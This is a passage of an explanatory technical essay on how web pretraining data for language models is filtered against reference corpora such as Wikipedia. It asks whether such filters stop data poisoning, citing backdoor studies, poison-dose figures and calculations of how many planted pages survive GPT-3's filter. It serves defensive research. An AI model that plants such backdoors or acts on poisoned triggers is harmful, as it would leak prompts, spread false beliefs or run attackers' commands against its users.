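# Filtering web pretraining data against curated reference corpora, and whether it defends against poisoning

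## How web text becomes training data, and how it can be poisoned

A large language model learns in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word or piece of a word (a token) over trillions of tokens of text, most of them from the public web. In post-training, its developers turn the result into a chatbot or an agent, using far smaller sets of examples that they usually curate in private. Anyone can put up a web page, so anyone can try to get text into pretraining. But developers discard nearly all web text before training, and many choose part of what they keep by scoring each page for its resemblance to a reference corpus, which is text they already trust, such as encyclopaedia articles, books or good answers to questions. Developers adopted these filters to get better models for the same money, and the filters may or may not also keep out text that somebody planted to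 corrupt the model.

### From the crawl to the training set

Most open pretraining datasets begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that grows by roughly one crawl a month. The August 2026 crawl took two weeks and collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Developers then process the pages in much the same steps, though the details differ. The Allen Institute for AI published its steps, with document counts, in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on its open models of that name. The institute started from 104 crawls, which held 252.6 billion documents. Suppose one of them is a page on which an amateur astronomer explains how to clean a telescope mirror.

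A program first extracts the text: it strips the HTML markup and the menus and keeps the sentences about the mirror. A blocklist of addresses then removes spam and adult sites, and further rules drop pages that are very short or very long, consist largely of symbols, repeat themselves or contain stock spam phrases. At some point during this filtering (the order varies), a small classifier estimates the language of the page and discards it unless it is English. According to *FineWeb2* (2025), about 40% of extracted documents pass the English test of FineWeb, another large open dataset, and the other 60% were used to build a multilingual dataset. The language filter in *Dolma* (2024), an earlier open corpus, removed a similar share, 61.69% of web pages by size. For Olmo 3, the rules and the language test together removed 84.6% of all documents and left 38.8 billion.

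These rules are crude and remove a lot of text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied several of them one at a time to a random sample of Common Crawl. The English test alone left 28.2% of the tokens, a rule against repetition left 45.3%, and a rule requiring at least two occurrences of common words such as "the" and "with" left 50.4%. None of these tests depends on what a page claims. They also remove good text in unusual formats. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the usual rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in web pages on science, code and mathematics, so the model's developers wrote separate rules for each domain. The astronomer's page may well be removed if it is mostly a table of focal lengths.

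Deduplication follows, because crawlers revisit the same sites and sites copy one another. The institute found that 67% of its remaining documents were exact copies of others, and removing them left 12.8 billion. Removing near-copies, such as the same article under a different header, reduced the total to 9.8 billion. A further pass cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more from within pages. One copy of the mirror page survives, without the boilerplate it shared with other pages on its site.

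A quality classifier scores the page only at this point. The institute sorted its documents into 24 topics, divided each topic into 20 bands by score, and sampled more heavily from the higher bands, repeating some documents. The training mix included at least one token from 3.15 billion web documents, about one in 80 of those the institute started with. Other pipelines keep a similarly small share. Mohri and colleagues calculate that DCLM-Baseline, another open dataset, retains 2.1% of the tokens in Common Crawl.

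### Why developers wanted a reference corpus

Rules catch malformed pages but are much less effective against well-formed pages with no useful content. Removing those typically takes a trained classifier, according to *FLUX* (2026), an account of a Common Crawl pipeline. A classifier needs examples of good and bad pages, but the web is too large for people to label every page. At one minute per page, one person would need about four thousand years to read the August 2026 crawl alone.

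So developers borrowed judgments that other people had already made. Wikipedia's editors have removed a lot of bad prose, and a sample of what they kept costs almost nothing to download. *OBELICS* (2023), a dataset of web pages with their images, used a simple filter modelled on GPT-3's. The filter was a logistic regression, a classifier that adds up a weight for each word in a page. Its positive examples came from Wikipedia and from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, and its negative examples were pages sampled from Common Crawl, so nobody had to label pages individually. But the classifier learns whatever happens to separate the two sets. That might be care and accuracy, but it might equally be vocabulary, tone or subject, and the training procedure can't distinguish between them.

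Reference corpora have changed over the years. *CCNet* (2019), an early pipeline, used Wikipedia but no classifier. It trained a language model on Wikipedia and sorted web pages by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under that model. *Olmo 3* used a classifier whose positive examples were synthetic instructions with their answers, explanations from a Reddit forum, and chatbot conversations. Some developers have used no reference corpus. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) avoided learned filters except for language identification, and its rules and deduplication still removed nearly 90% of documents.

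### Four kinds of poison

Poison is text that someone adds to training data to change how the resulting model behaves. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds by their effect.

Denial of service makes a model produce gibberish whenever the prompt contains a trigger, a string chosen by the attacker. A publisher might use this to spoil the output of any model that retrieves its pages. Context extraction makes the model repeat its own prompt when the trigger appears, including any confidential instructions from the company that deployed it. In jailbreaking, the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. These three attacks are backdoors, so a tester who does not know the trigger will probably see nothing wrong. Belief manipulation makes the model favour one brand of printer over another,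 for example, or state that the shorter of two rivers is the longer. It needs no trigger, so it can affect every user who asks about the subject.

The four kinds also use quite different text. A perplexity filter might catch the gibberish, and a toxicity filter might catch some of the jailbreaking examples. Zhang and colleagues expected context extraction and belief manipulation to pass most filters because both consist of ordinary English, but they ran no filters to check this.

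### How much poison it takes

They did test whether poison outlasts post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, from scratch on 100 billion tokens of Dolma, with one kind of poison at a time making up 0.1% of the data. The poison consisted of chats between a user and an assistant, scattered at random through the data. Every model then went through clean post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

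The denial-of-service attack survived post-training almost intact. Poisoned models produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, but without it their output was no more garbled than that of clean models. Context extraction also persisted, and in models above a billion parameters the trigger leaked more of the prompt than a hand-written extraction attack did on clean models. To test belief manipulation, the researchers wrote 50 comparisons of products and 50 of facts. On questions held out from training, the poisoned models favoured the planted answer more often than the clean ones did. Jailbreaking failed because safety training overwrote it, although the trigger still often made the model's answers incoherent. The researchers then reduced the amount of denial-of-service poison by factors of ten, and the lowest amount with a clear effect after post-training was 0.001%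 of tokens.

All of these models saw the same amount of text, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the share of poison from that of the number of poisoned documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) separated the two. The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about twenty tokens per parameter, so the largest saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents carrying a denial-of-service backdoor to each dataset. They also halved and doubled the clean data for the two smaller sizes, and ran every setting with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

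One hundred poisoned documents were too few to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. With 250, the perplexity of the output rose by more than 200 after the trigger, and a rise of 50 already means visible damage. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data of the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of that of the 13-billion-parameter model. The backdoor worked about equally well in both, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller in the larger model. Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of poisoned examples with a backdoor that switches a model's output from English to German, and when they poisoned the fine-tuning of an existing chatbot while varying the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

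The two studies are more consistent than their headline percentages suggest. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect when they poisoned 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, or a million tokens, but the effect was not clear at the next dose down, 100,000. The 420,000 tokens that sufficed for Souly's group fall between those doses. The comparison is rough because Zhang's group measured the effect after post-training and Souly's group measured it before. Souly's group did not test whether its pretraining backdoors survive post-training, and it found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

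Gibberish is also probably among the easiest things to teach a model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor for a harder behaviour, making a command-line agent run an attacker's command. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or around half a million short documents, and then put the models through clean post-training that included reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. In one run of their 4-billion-parameter model, a rare string used as the trigger produced the command on 20.0% of prompts, counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. A trigger that occurs naturally in file paths reached 92.7% at the same dose. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rate for the rare string was 1.4%, also in a single run, so a filter that removed 99.5% of the poison at random would have made the attack much weaker without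 ending it. The claim that a near-constant number of documents is enough therefore seems well supported for simple backdoors, but the dose still mattered a great deal for this one.

### Counting the pages that get through

Developers mostly describe a filter by the share of bad pages it removes. This is reasonable for ordinary junk, because if 95% of the spam goes, a vast amount of better text dilutes the rest. Dilution does not protect against poison whose effect depends on the number of poisoned pages rather than their share of the data. If an attacker plants 10,000 distinct pages and a filter removes 95% of them, 500 get through, twice the number that sufficed in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. To hold the attacker to 100 pages, the number that failed in those experiments, the filter would have to remove 99%, or 99.9% if the attacker planted 100,000. The number of poisoned pages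 that reach training is *N* × *s*, where *N* is the number planted, which the attacker chooses, and *s* is the fraction that survives filtering. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used the same relation in reverse to estimate how many web pages an attacker would have to reach with planted comments. Hu and colleagues concluded that filters need near-perfect recall, meaning that they must catch almost every poisoned document.

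A filter can also remove most poisoned pages without detecting that they are poisoned. A pipeline that keeps 2.1% of all pages would cut 10,000 planted pages to about 210 if they survived at the same rate as average web text, fewer than the 250 that sufficed for an attack. That reduction might stop a careless attacker. But much of the average crawl is not in English, so a fluent English page is more likely to survive. If it also scores well, a developer who repeats high-scoring documents may train on it more than once. A fairer test of a filter compares the survival rates of poisoned and legitimate pages of the same kind.

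It is unclear whether a filter built on a reference corpus defends against an adversary, or selects for style and protects the model only by accident. The theory of semi-verified learning offers a credible reason to hope for a defence, since it shows that a small set of uncorrupted examples can sometimes help a learner learn from a large corrupted set. However, Graf and colleagues note that developers did not design quality filters specifically to detect adversarial text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) also found that the pipelines that removed text from one working poisoning service removed real technical documentation under the same formatting rule.

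Filtering protects against poisoning by accident only while attackers write badly and developers want the filter for other reasons. Developers may lose those reasons. Mohri and colleagues trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Given enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text. They extrapolate that the same could hold for a pool of 240 trillion tokens with training compute of about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They make an exception for harmful data, such as false text that looks identical to good text, but report that they did not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl.

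## What semi-verified learning requires of trusted data

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) introduced semi-verified learning. Its guarantees depend on where the trusted examples come from and how the learner uses them, and quality filters differ from the theory in both respects.

### A few checked points among many bad ones

In the semi-verified model, a learner receives *n* data points. A fraction α of them are honest, meaning they are drawn independently from the target distribution *p\**. The other (1 − α)*n* are arbitrary, and may be noise or points an adversary chose after inspecting the honest ones. The learner isn't told which points are honest, but it also receives *k* verified points known to come from *p\**, with *k* far smaller than *n*. Charikar and colleagues, who named the model, asked whether the large untrusted set lets the learner do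 better than it could with the *k* verified points alone.

Suppose a learner wants to estimate the average word frequencies in honest text, and each data point lists the frequencies of 10,000 words on one web page. If at least 51% of the points are honest, an algorithm can get close to that average without any verified points. If only 10% are honest, it can't, because an adversary can fill the other 90% with nine copies of the honest data, each shifted to a different average. The learner then faces ten clusters that look equally genuine.

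The learner can still narrow the answer down to ten candidates. This is list-decodable learning, which Balcan and others introduced in 2008. The learner returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is good. Bad points that resemble the honest ones shift the estimate only slightly, and the algorithm can split off the rest because they form a separate cluster. The list can be short because a cluster needs about a fraction α of the data to pass for the honest one, and only about 1/α clusters of that size fit into the dataset.

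The guarantee for averages goes as follows. Suppose the honest points have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, and *n* is at least *d*/α, where *d* is the number of measurements per point (here 10,000). Then with high probability the algorithm returns at most O(1/α) candidates, and at least one of them lies within

O(σ √(log(2/α)/α))

of the true average, where O hides a constant factor. At α = 0.1 the square root comes to about 5.5. The number of measurements does not appear in the error, which is what makes the result useful. If the variance is close to σ² in every direction, a typical honest page lies about 100σ from the average, so anyone who averaged verified pages alone would need about 330 of them to get within 5.5σ (constants aside).

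Choosing from the list takes far fewer verified points. Suppose two candidates lie 20σ apart and one is exactly right. A verified point then falls nearer to the wrong one at most 1% of the time. The chance of a mistake falls exponentially with the number of verified points, so the number required grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. For some problems, Charikar and colleagues need just one verified point, because the untrusted data have already restricted the answer to a small region. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) makes a similar point about a more general model, in which each data point has its own probability of corruption. Estimation is generally impossible if every point's probability is at least one half, but a few points with a probability of zero can make it possible.

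The best candidate on a short list may still be some distance from the true mean. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) works out what greater accuracy requires when the honest data follow a Gaussian distribution with a variance of one in every direction. To bring the error down to ε, the list must grow to about exp(log²(1/α)/ε²) candidates, and the learner then needs about log²(1/α)/ε⁴ trusted points to choose among them. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, and again ignoring constants, that means more than a billion candidates but only about 85 trusted points. Nobody could run the algorithm, since it needs an untrusted dataset exponentially larger than the list, but it shows that a small trusted set can in principle be enough to choose an accurate estimate from a very long list.

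A method that relies on verified points can also produce a list of candidate answers when no points are verified. The learner draws *k* points at random from the untrusted data, treats them as verified, runs the method, records the answer, and repeats. With α = 0.1 and *k* = 3, a random triple is entirely honest with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, so the learner needs about 1,000 triples to expect one honest triple, and about 3,000 to be 95% sure of having one. *First Order Stochastic Optimization with Oblivious Noise* (2024) builds its list of candidate averages this way, from the averages of many small random groups. In general, the list has about (1/α)^*k* entries, and each verified point the learner has shortens it by a factor of 1/α.

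Anyone who can check individual samples can get *k* verified points from the untrusted pool with about *k*/α checks, as Black and Ye (2025) note in *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries*. Three verified points at α = 0.1 would take about 30 checks. The points that pass are also a fair sample of the honest data in that pool, which a corpus from somewhere else may not be.

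### Crowds in which most reviewers are bad

*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) later showed that the honest share can be even lower in crowdsourcing. It considers *n* items, each with a true yes-or-no value, and a crowd of reviewers who each rate a random *r* of them. A fraction α of the reviewers are good and get each item wrong with probability *p*, while the others may collude to mislead. The learner also gets the true values of a few random items, and this number does not grow with *n*. It can then recover nearly all the values if α > 1/(2 − 2*p*)^*r*. If each reviewer rates ten items, more than 1 in 1,024 reviewers must be good when the good ones make no errors, and more than about 1 in 357 when their error rate is 10%.

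The proof works by elimination. Ten yes-or-no ratings can combine in 1,024 ways. For each set of ten items, the learner keeps only the combinations that more than 1/1,024 of its reviewers submitted. The true combination always survives because good reviewers exceed that share, and at least one false combination must drop out. Enough overlapping sets leave only a few groups of consistent answers, and the learner uses the verified values to choose between them. If good reviewers make up 1/1,024 of the crowd or less, the bad reviewers can make every combination equally common, and the dataset then contains no information. The method needs around *n*^*r* reviewers, where *n* is the number of items and *r* is the number each reviewer rates. For 1,000 items and ten ratings each, that is 10³⁰ reviewers.

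"Good" data here means only data from the population the learner should describe. In Meister and Valiant's example, the good reviewers are the full-time students in a survey of all customers, and the other customers may simply have different tastes. The verified points identify the target population in the same way whether the other customers are lying or honest.

*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) applies the idea to training a classifier. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard guarantee of a low error rate with high probability.) In the simplest case, 20% of workers are honest and never make mistakes. When more than 80% of the crowd agree on a label, at least one honest worker is among them, so the label is right. When agreement is weaker, the learner asks a trusted expert for the label and discards every worker who got it wrong, which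 is at least a fifth of the crowd. A constant number of questions to the expert is enough, even when 80% of workers are adversarial. However, the adversary can corrupt only the labels, not the items, whereas someone who poisons web data writes the whole page. The method also relies on each worker supplying many labels, so one wrong answer can remove all of that worker's contributions. A filter that scores pages separately removes only the page it rejects, not others from the same source.

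### Where quality filters depart from the model

Semi-verified learning requires that somebody has checked the verified points. A developer who downloads a sample of Wikipedia relies on its editors for this, and whether they or anyone else verified the corpora in use is a separate question. Small lapses in checking can matter a great deal, at least in image classification. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) added a few poisoned images to the trusted sets used by five defences against poisoned training images.

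| Defence | Trusted images | Result with a clean set | Poisoned images added | Result afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector (finds poisoned images) | 100 | 99.95% caught | 1 | 3.11% caught |
| MNTD (finds poisoned models; 50 is guessing, 100 is perfect) | 1,000 | 99.92 | 10 | 62.78 |
| Neural Cleanse (removes backdoors) | 1,000 | attack works on 18.83% | 30 | 62.67% |
| I-BAU (removes backdoors) | 1,000 | attack works on 12.58% | 8 | 81.82% |
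| MW-Net (trains despite wrong labels) | 100 | accuracy 91.18% | 20 | 81.84% |

The figures do not apply to text filters, because none of these defences works like one, and a classifier trained on thousands of Wikipedia articles would barely change if one of them were bad. But they do show that "mostly clean" can be a much weaker property than "verified".

The verified points must also come from the same distribution as the honest data, and a quality filter that uses Wikipedia as its reference clearly doesn't meet this requirement. Wikipedia articles are not a random sample of honest web pages, and developers want models that also learn from forums, manuals and code. Wikipedia would be a proper verified set if a developer wanted a model of encyclopaedia prose. In that case *p\** would be encyclopaedia prose, and the amateur astronomer's page about telescope mirrors would count as noise. In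 the example with ten candidate averages, suppose one candidate is the true average of honest web text and another is the average of planted pages written in the style of an encyclopaedia. A developer with verified points from honest web text would pick the true average, but one with points from Wikipedia could well pick the planted one, because it lies closer to those points.

The biggest difference, though, is in what the trusted data are used to evaluate. In the semi-verified model, an algorithm derives a few candidate answers from the untrusted points as a group, then uses the verified points to choose between them. A quality filter compares each document with the reference corpus and keeps or discards it before there is any answer to test. The algorithm of Charikar and colleagues also removes individual points, but only after fitting all of them together and finding which ones distort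 the fit, so it can remove points that look unremarkable individually. The closest equivalent for language models would be to train several models on different parts of the crawl and use checked questions to choose between them. That would be expensive, and it would still miss a backdoor unless one of the questions happened to contain the trigger.

### Documents with equal features pass equally often

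There is a simple limit on any filter that judges documents separately. Let φ(*x*) stand for the features that the filter computes from document *x*, such as its word counts, and suppose that the decision depends on nothing else. Let *a*(*v*) be the probability that the filter keeps a document whose features are *v* (for a filter with a fixed cut-off, this is 0 or 1). Then

P(kept | poisoned, φ(*x*) = *v*) = *a*(*v*) = P(kept | honest, φ(*x*) = *v*).

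Filtering does not change the share of poison among documents with the same features. If one in 100,000 of them was poisoned before filtering, one in 100,000 should be poisoned afterwards, provided the filter keeps any of them.

For example, the word-weighting classifier behind OBELICS gives exactly the same score to "The Rhine is longer than the Elbe", which is true, and "The Elbe is longer than the Rhine", which is false, because both contain the same words the same number of times. A classifier that also counted pairs of neighbouring words could in principle separate them. But it would have learned its weights by distinguishing Wikipedia from the rest of the crawl, which would teach it little about which river is longer.

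Averaging *a*(*v*) over the features gives an overall survival rate of Σ P(*v* | poisoned) *a*(*v*) for poison and Σ P(*v* | honest) *a*(*v*) for honest pages. These rates differ by at most the total variation distance between the two feature distributions, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one set of feature values. A filter can therefore do well only if poison and honest text differ in the features it measures, and the attacker chooses how the poison is written. Poison can even have the higher survival rate, since much of the honest web is badly written.

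Filtering may still catch some poisoned pages despite this limit. Gibberish has unusual features, and a filter could search for the trigger if its designers knew it. The limit also doesn't apply to methods that look at many documents together, since 250 pages that share a rare string might stand out as a group even if each looks ordinary. But resemblance to a reference corpus is measured one page at a time, and a well-written false claim can resemble the corpus as much as a true one.

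### Average error and rare prompts

Even if a developer met all these conditions, the guarantees would address a different problem. Charikar and colleagues concentrate on datasets in which honest points are the minority, whereas in the largest model that Souly's group poisoned, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. With so little poison, verified points aren't needed to decide which of several equally plausible groups of documents is the honest one. Three documents drawn at random are almost certainly all clean, and the factor of 1/α that each verified point saves is practically 1.

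Most of the crawl is arguably junk, and if junk counts as corrupt, the honest share falls well below half. This may be part of why trusted data help a developer get a better model on average. But the guarantees only bound the average error over *p\**, and a backdoor causes failures on a tiny part of it. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million and the model fails on it every time, the overall failure rate rises by 0.0001 percentage points.

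Tighter bounds for mostly clean data would not obviously fix this. Charikar and colleagues cite one method for estimating averages with an error proportional to √(1 − α), which is about 0.0013 when poison makes up 0.00016% of the data. That is the error in an average, not a chatbot's failure rate, but even a 0.13% bound on the failure rate would allow a trigger that occurs in one prompt in a thousand and works every time. A slanted claim about a single product could also fall within that bound, without any trigger.

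The general theorem also assumes that the loss is convex, which roughly means that it has a single valley. The loss of a neural network is not convex. Even for linear classification, which satisfies the assumption, Charikar and colleagues concede that their bound is essentially vacuous, because a classifier that ignores its input already meets it.

### Defences that use verified examples against poison

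Some researchers have used small trusted sets to look for poison directly, though mostly in images. Zeng and colleagues found such defences fragile and asked where a clean set could come from if all the data are suspect. Human inspection was a poor source. They gave 48 professional annotators datasets of 1,000 small images, 10% of them poisoned. The annotators caught 91.67% of the poison when the attack had changed only the labels. When it had changed the pixels slightly and left the labels correct, they missed over 86%, compared with about 90% for random guessing.

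Meta-Sift starts with no verified examples and assumes only that poison is the minority. It looks for a split of the dataset in which a model trained on one part does badly on the other, on the theory that poisoned images follow a different pattern from clean ones. A small network learns a weight for each image, and the images with the highest average weight over several runs form the clean set. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training images in ten classes, Meta-Sift was tested against twelve attacks and picked 1,000 images each time, none of them poisoned. Using these images, a frequency-based detector caught 88.54% of the poison from one common backdoor attack, compared with 89.27% using a truly clean set and 44.88% using a random sample. However, the attacks were large, with poison making up either 10% to 33% of the attacked class or 20% of the whole dataset.

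*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a much smaller trusted set and includes known poison in it. According to the paper, other defences assume 100 or 1,000 clean images, and De-Pois assumes 20% of the training data, or 10,000 images on CIFAR-10. SAGE uses 22 images, with two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. A network trained on a separate image collection turns every image into a list of 256 numbers. SAGE uses these lists to compare each unverified image with the 22 trusted examples, and gives the most similar examples the most weight. If at least half of the total weight falls on the two poisoned examples, it discards the unverified image.

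The attacks altered pixels but left labels correct, and annotators mostly miss attacks of this kind. In the tests where the attacker wanted one particular image misclassified, 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images were poisoned. In every setting, SAGE found more than 480 of them on average and cut the attack's success rate, which had ranged from 15% to 100%, to at most 5%. Between a third and a half of the 769 to 995 images it removed were clean. SAGE was less effective against backdoors, cutting one's success rate from 91% to 13% but another's only from 94% to 46%. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection with 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%, apparently because the attack needed most of the poisoned images to remain in the training data.

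SAGE comes closer to the semi-verified model than a quality filter does. Its verified examples come from the contaminated dataset itself, so the clean ones resemble the rest of the clean data, and this seems to matter. When Han and colleagues drew the clean examples at random instead of evenly from every class, SAGE wrongly removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images, up from about 200. A reference corpus that covers a few kinds of writing well and the others hardly at all might have a similar problem.

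But SAGE still judges one image at a time, and it depends on new poison resembling the poison already found. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make the poisoned examples more varied, but they did not test this or try SAGE on text. The two confirmed poisoned examples may be the hardest part to supply. By Black and Ye's arithmetic, a developer checking at random would have to look at about 200 images to find two poisoned ones if 1% of the data were poisoned. If 0.00016% of documents were poisoned, the developer would have to check about 1.25 million and recognise the two poisoned ones on sight.

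## GPT-3: a classifier trained on Wikipedia, books and WebText

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, mostly on web pages that a classifier had picked for their resemblance to a reference corpus. An appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes this filter in less than a page. Later developers changed the method, and the filter is now mainly of historical interest, but its rule is simple enough that one can calculate how many poisoned pages would have passed it. One group also rebuilt the filter to find out what its scores measured.

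### From perplexity to a classifier

A year earlier, *CCNet* had scored web pages by their perplexity under a model of Wikipedia. The model was a 5-gram model, which predicts each token from the four before it, using counts of token sequences in Wikipedia. For a passage of *N* tokens *t*₁ to *t*_*N*, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log P(*t*ᵢ | *t*ᵢ₋₄, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁)),

so text made of sequences that are common in Wikipedia gets a low value. The pipeline did this for 48 languages and divided the pages in each language into equal thirds, called head, middle and tail. Journalism mostly landed in the head. Lists of keywords landed in the tail, but so did blog comments that read like speech and specialist forums with their own jargon. CCNet's developers thought some of this text might be useful, so they deleted nothing on the basis of its score and left that choice to users.

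Word representations trained on text from the head did score higher on an English analogy test, at 77.9 compared with 62.0 for the tail. However, a model that looks back only four tokens is of little use for checking whether a claim is true. In "The Rhine is longer than the Elbe", the four words before "Elbe" are "is longer than the", so if each word is one token, no single prediction involves both rivers. Swapping the names changes the perplexity only because Wikipedia uses them at different rates in those positions.

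OpenAI used a classifier instead. Its positive examples came from Wikipedia, a corpus of books from the web, and WebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Its negative examples were unfiltered pages from Common Crawl. A program split each page into words, used a hash function to assign every word to one of a fixed number of buckets, and counted the words in each bucket. Hashing avoids storing a vocabulary, but unrelated words sometimes share a bucket. The counts also discard word order.

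Logistic regression then learned a weight *w*ⱼ for each bucket. A page with counts *c*ⱼ gets the score

*s* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* + Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ))),

where *b* is a constant. If the expression in the inner brackets comes to 0, the score is 0.5; at 2.2 it is 0.9, and at −6.9 it is 0.001. Training raises the weights of words that are more common in the reference corpora and lowers the weights of words that are more common in the crawl. The score is therefore an estimate of how likely a page is to have come from the reference corpora rather than the crawl. Nobody had judged the negative examples to be bad, and some of them were presumably excellent.

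OpenAI applied the classifier to 41 monthly crawls from 2016 to 2019, which held 45 terabytes of compressed text. After filtering, 570 gigabytes remained, or about 400 billion tokens. Gao (2021) estimates in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* that filtering discarded about 98.7% of the data.

### A threshold drawn at random

The filter had no fixed cut-off. For each page, the code drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which most draws are small and a few are very large, and kept the page if the draw exceeded 1 − *s*. The code used the version of the distribution in NumPy, a numerical library, which starts at zero and satisfies

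P(draw > *x*) = (1 + *x*)^−α.

(The textbook version starts at 1, so it would have let every page through.) The parameter α determines how quickly large draws become rare, and Brown and colleagues set it to 9. Substituting 1 − *s* for *x* gives

P(kept) = (2 − *s*)^−9.

Half of all draws fall below 0.08, so a page needs a score of about 0.92 to have a 50% chance of being kept. The table applies the formula to poisoned pages. The last column uses the 250 documents that were enough to plant a simple backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

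| Score | Survival rate | Survivors from 1,000 poisoned pages | Poisoned pages needed for 250 survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2 | 128,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 26 | 9,600 |
| 0.9 | 42.4% | 424 | 590 |
| 1 | 100% | 1,000 | 250 |

GPT-3's training run of 300 billion tokens covered only 44% of the filtered crawl, so about 187 of the 424 surviving pages in the third row would have reached the model. That is between the 100 documents that failed in Souly's experiments and the 250 that worked. The largest model in those experiments was less than a tenth the size of GPT-3.

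Brown and colleagues wanted mostly high-scoring pages, but also some that were unlike the reference corpora. They chose α to match the distribution of scores that the classifier gave to WebText, and found that the resampling improved the model's predictions on a range of text from outside its training distribution. A random draw suits their aim better than a fixed cut-off. Suppose the amateur astronomer's page on telescope mirrors is chatty and full of jargon, and scores 0.3. A cut-off at 0.5 would remove every page with that score, whereas the random draw keeps about one in 120.

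The same leniency helps an attacker. Even if every poisoned page scored 0, one in 512 would survive on average, so the filter can be expected to remove at most 99.8% of poison. At that rate, only about 100 of an attacker's 50,000 pages would get through. Writing style matters far more than this minimum survival rate, because a page that scores 0.9 is 217 times as likely to survive as one that scores 0. It is also about 33 times as likely to survive as the average page, assuming OpenAI kept roughly the same share of pages as of text, 1.3%.

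The random draw removes more high-scoring poison than a cut-off at 0.5 would. At a score of 0.9, it removes more than half the poisoned pages, all of which would pass the cut-off. But it removes clean pages with that score at the same rate, as any filter must if it relies only on the pages' features.

### The filters that followed

*The Pile* (2021), an open dataset, used the same random rule with a different classifier. Its developers used fastText, a fast linear classifier that here counted pairs of neighbouring words as well as single words. Their positive examples came only from OpenWebText2, an open imitation of WebText. They set α to 3 because that kept the amount of text they needed, 23.9% of what they had. GPT-3's setting of 9 would have kept 6.0%, several times OpenAI's share, so the strictness of such a filter depends on how the classifier's scores are distributed as well as on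 α.

Gao, who had also worked on The Pile, then tested whether stricter filtering gives better models. He filtered Common Crawl at six values of α from 1 to 8 and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 gigabytes of text from each. Average accuracy over 13 tasks rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. Gao attributes the fall to Goodhart's law, which holds that a proxy stops tracking what it stands for once people optimise it hard enough. His strictest filter discarded 93% of pages, a smaller share than OpenAI's filter did.

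He also measured how much of the surviving text resembled books. This share stayed roughly level until the filter was discarding about 60% of pages, and then dropped sharply. It should have risen with stricter filtering if the classifier had been finding good writing of every kind. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier. This is fairly direct evidence that the classifier selected for resemblance to OpenWebText2. GPT-3's filter might have kept more book-like text, since its positive examples included books, but the same problem could arise with any kind of writing missing from its reference corpora.

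Google used similar filters for GLaM and PaLM. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a linear classifier on hashed features, with Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as positive examples. Google also sampled pages with a Pareto distribution and kept some low-scoring ones, to guard against systematic biases in the classifier. Accounts of the filter for PaLM (2022) differ slightly. *AboutMe* (2024) lists it as a Wikipedia classifier that samples pages by score, while *Data Caricatures* (2025) rebuilt it with Wikipedia, OpenWebText and books as positive examples.

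For its LLaMA models, Meta used pages that Wikipedia cites as references, rather than GPT-3's reference corpora, as its examples of good text. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) ran five crawls through the CCNet pipeline and trained a linear classifier to separate those cited pages from random web pages. They discarded every page not classified as a reference. The text left after this step, deduplication and CCNet's own filtering made up 67% of the training mix.

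Wikipedia's citations are arguably a better guide to which pages to trust than its own prose. An editor who cites a page relies on it to support a claim, so the positive examples reflect thousands of judgments about reliability. They also include newspapers, journals and official sites, which are written very differently from an encyclopaedia. But a linear classifier probably learns the words that cited pages tend to use, and an invented news report can use them too. Because LLaMA's filter had a fixed cut-off, it would have removed all the poison that scored below it and kept the rest.

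*DataComp-LM* (2024) tested several reference corpora, including GPT-3's mix of Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books, but chose instruction data and Reddit answers instead.

### High school newspapers

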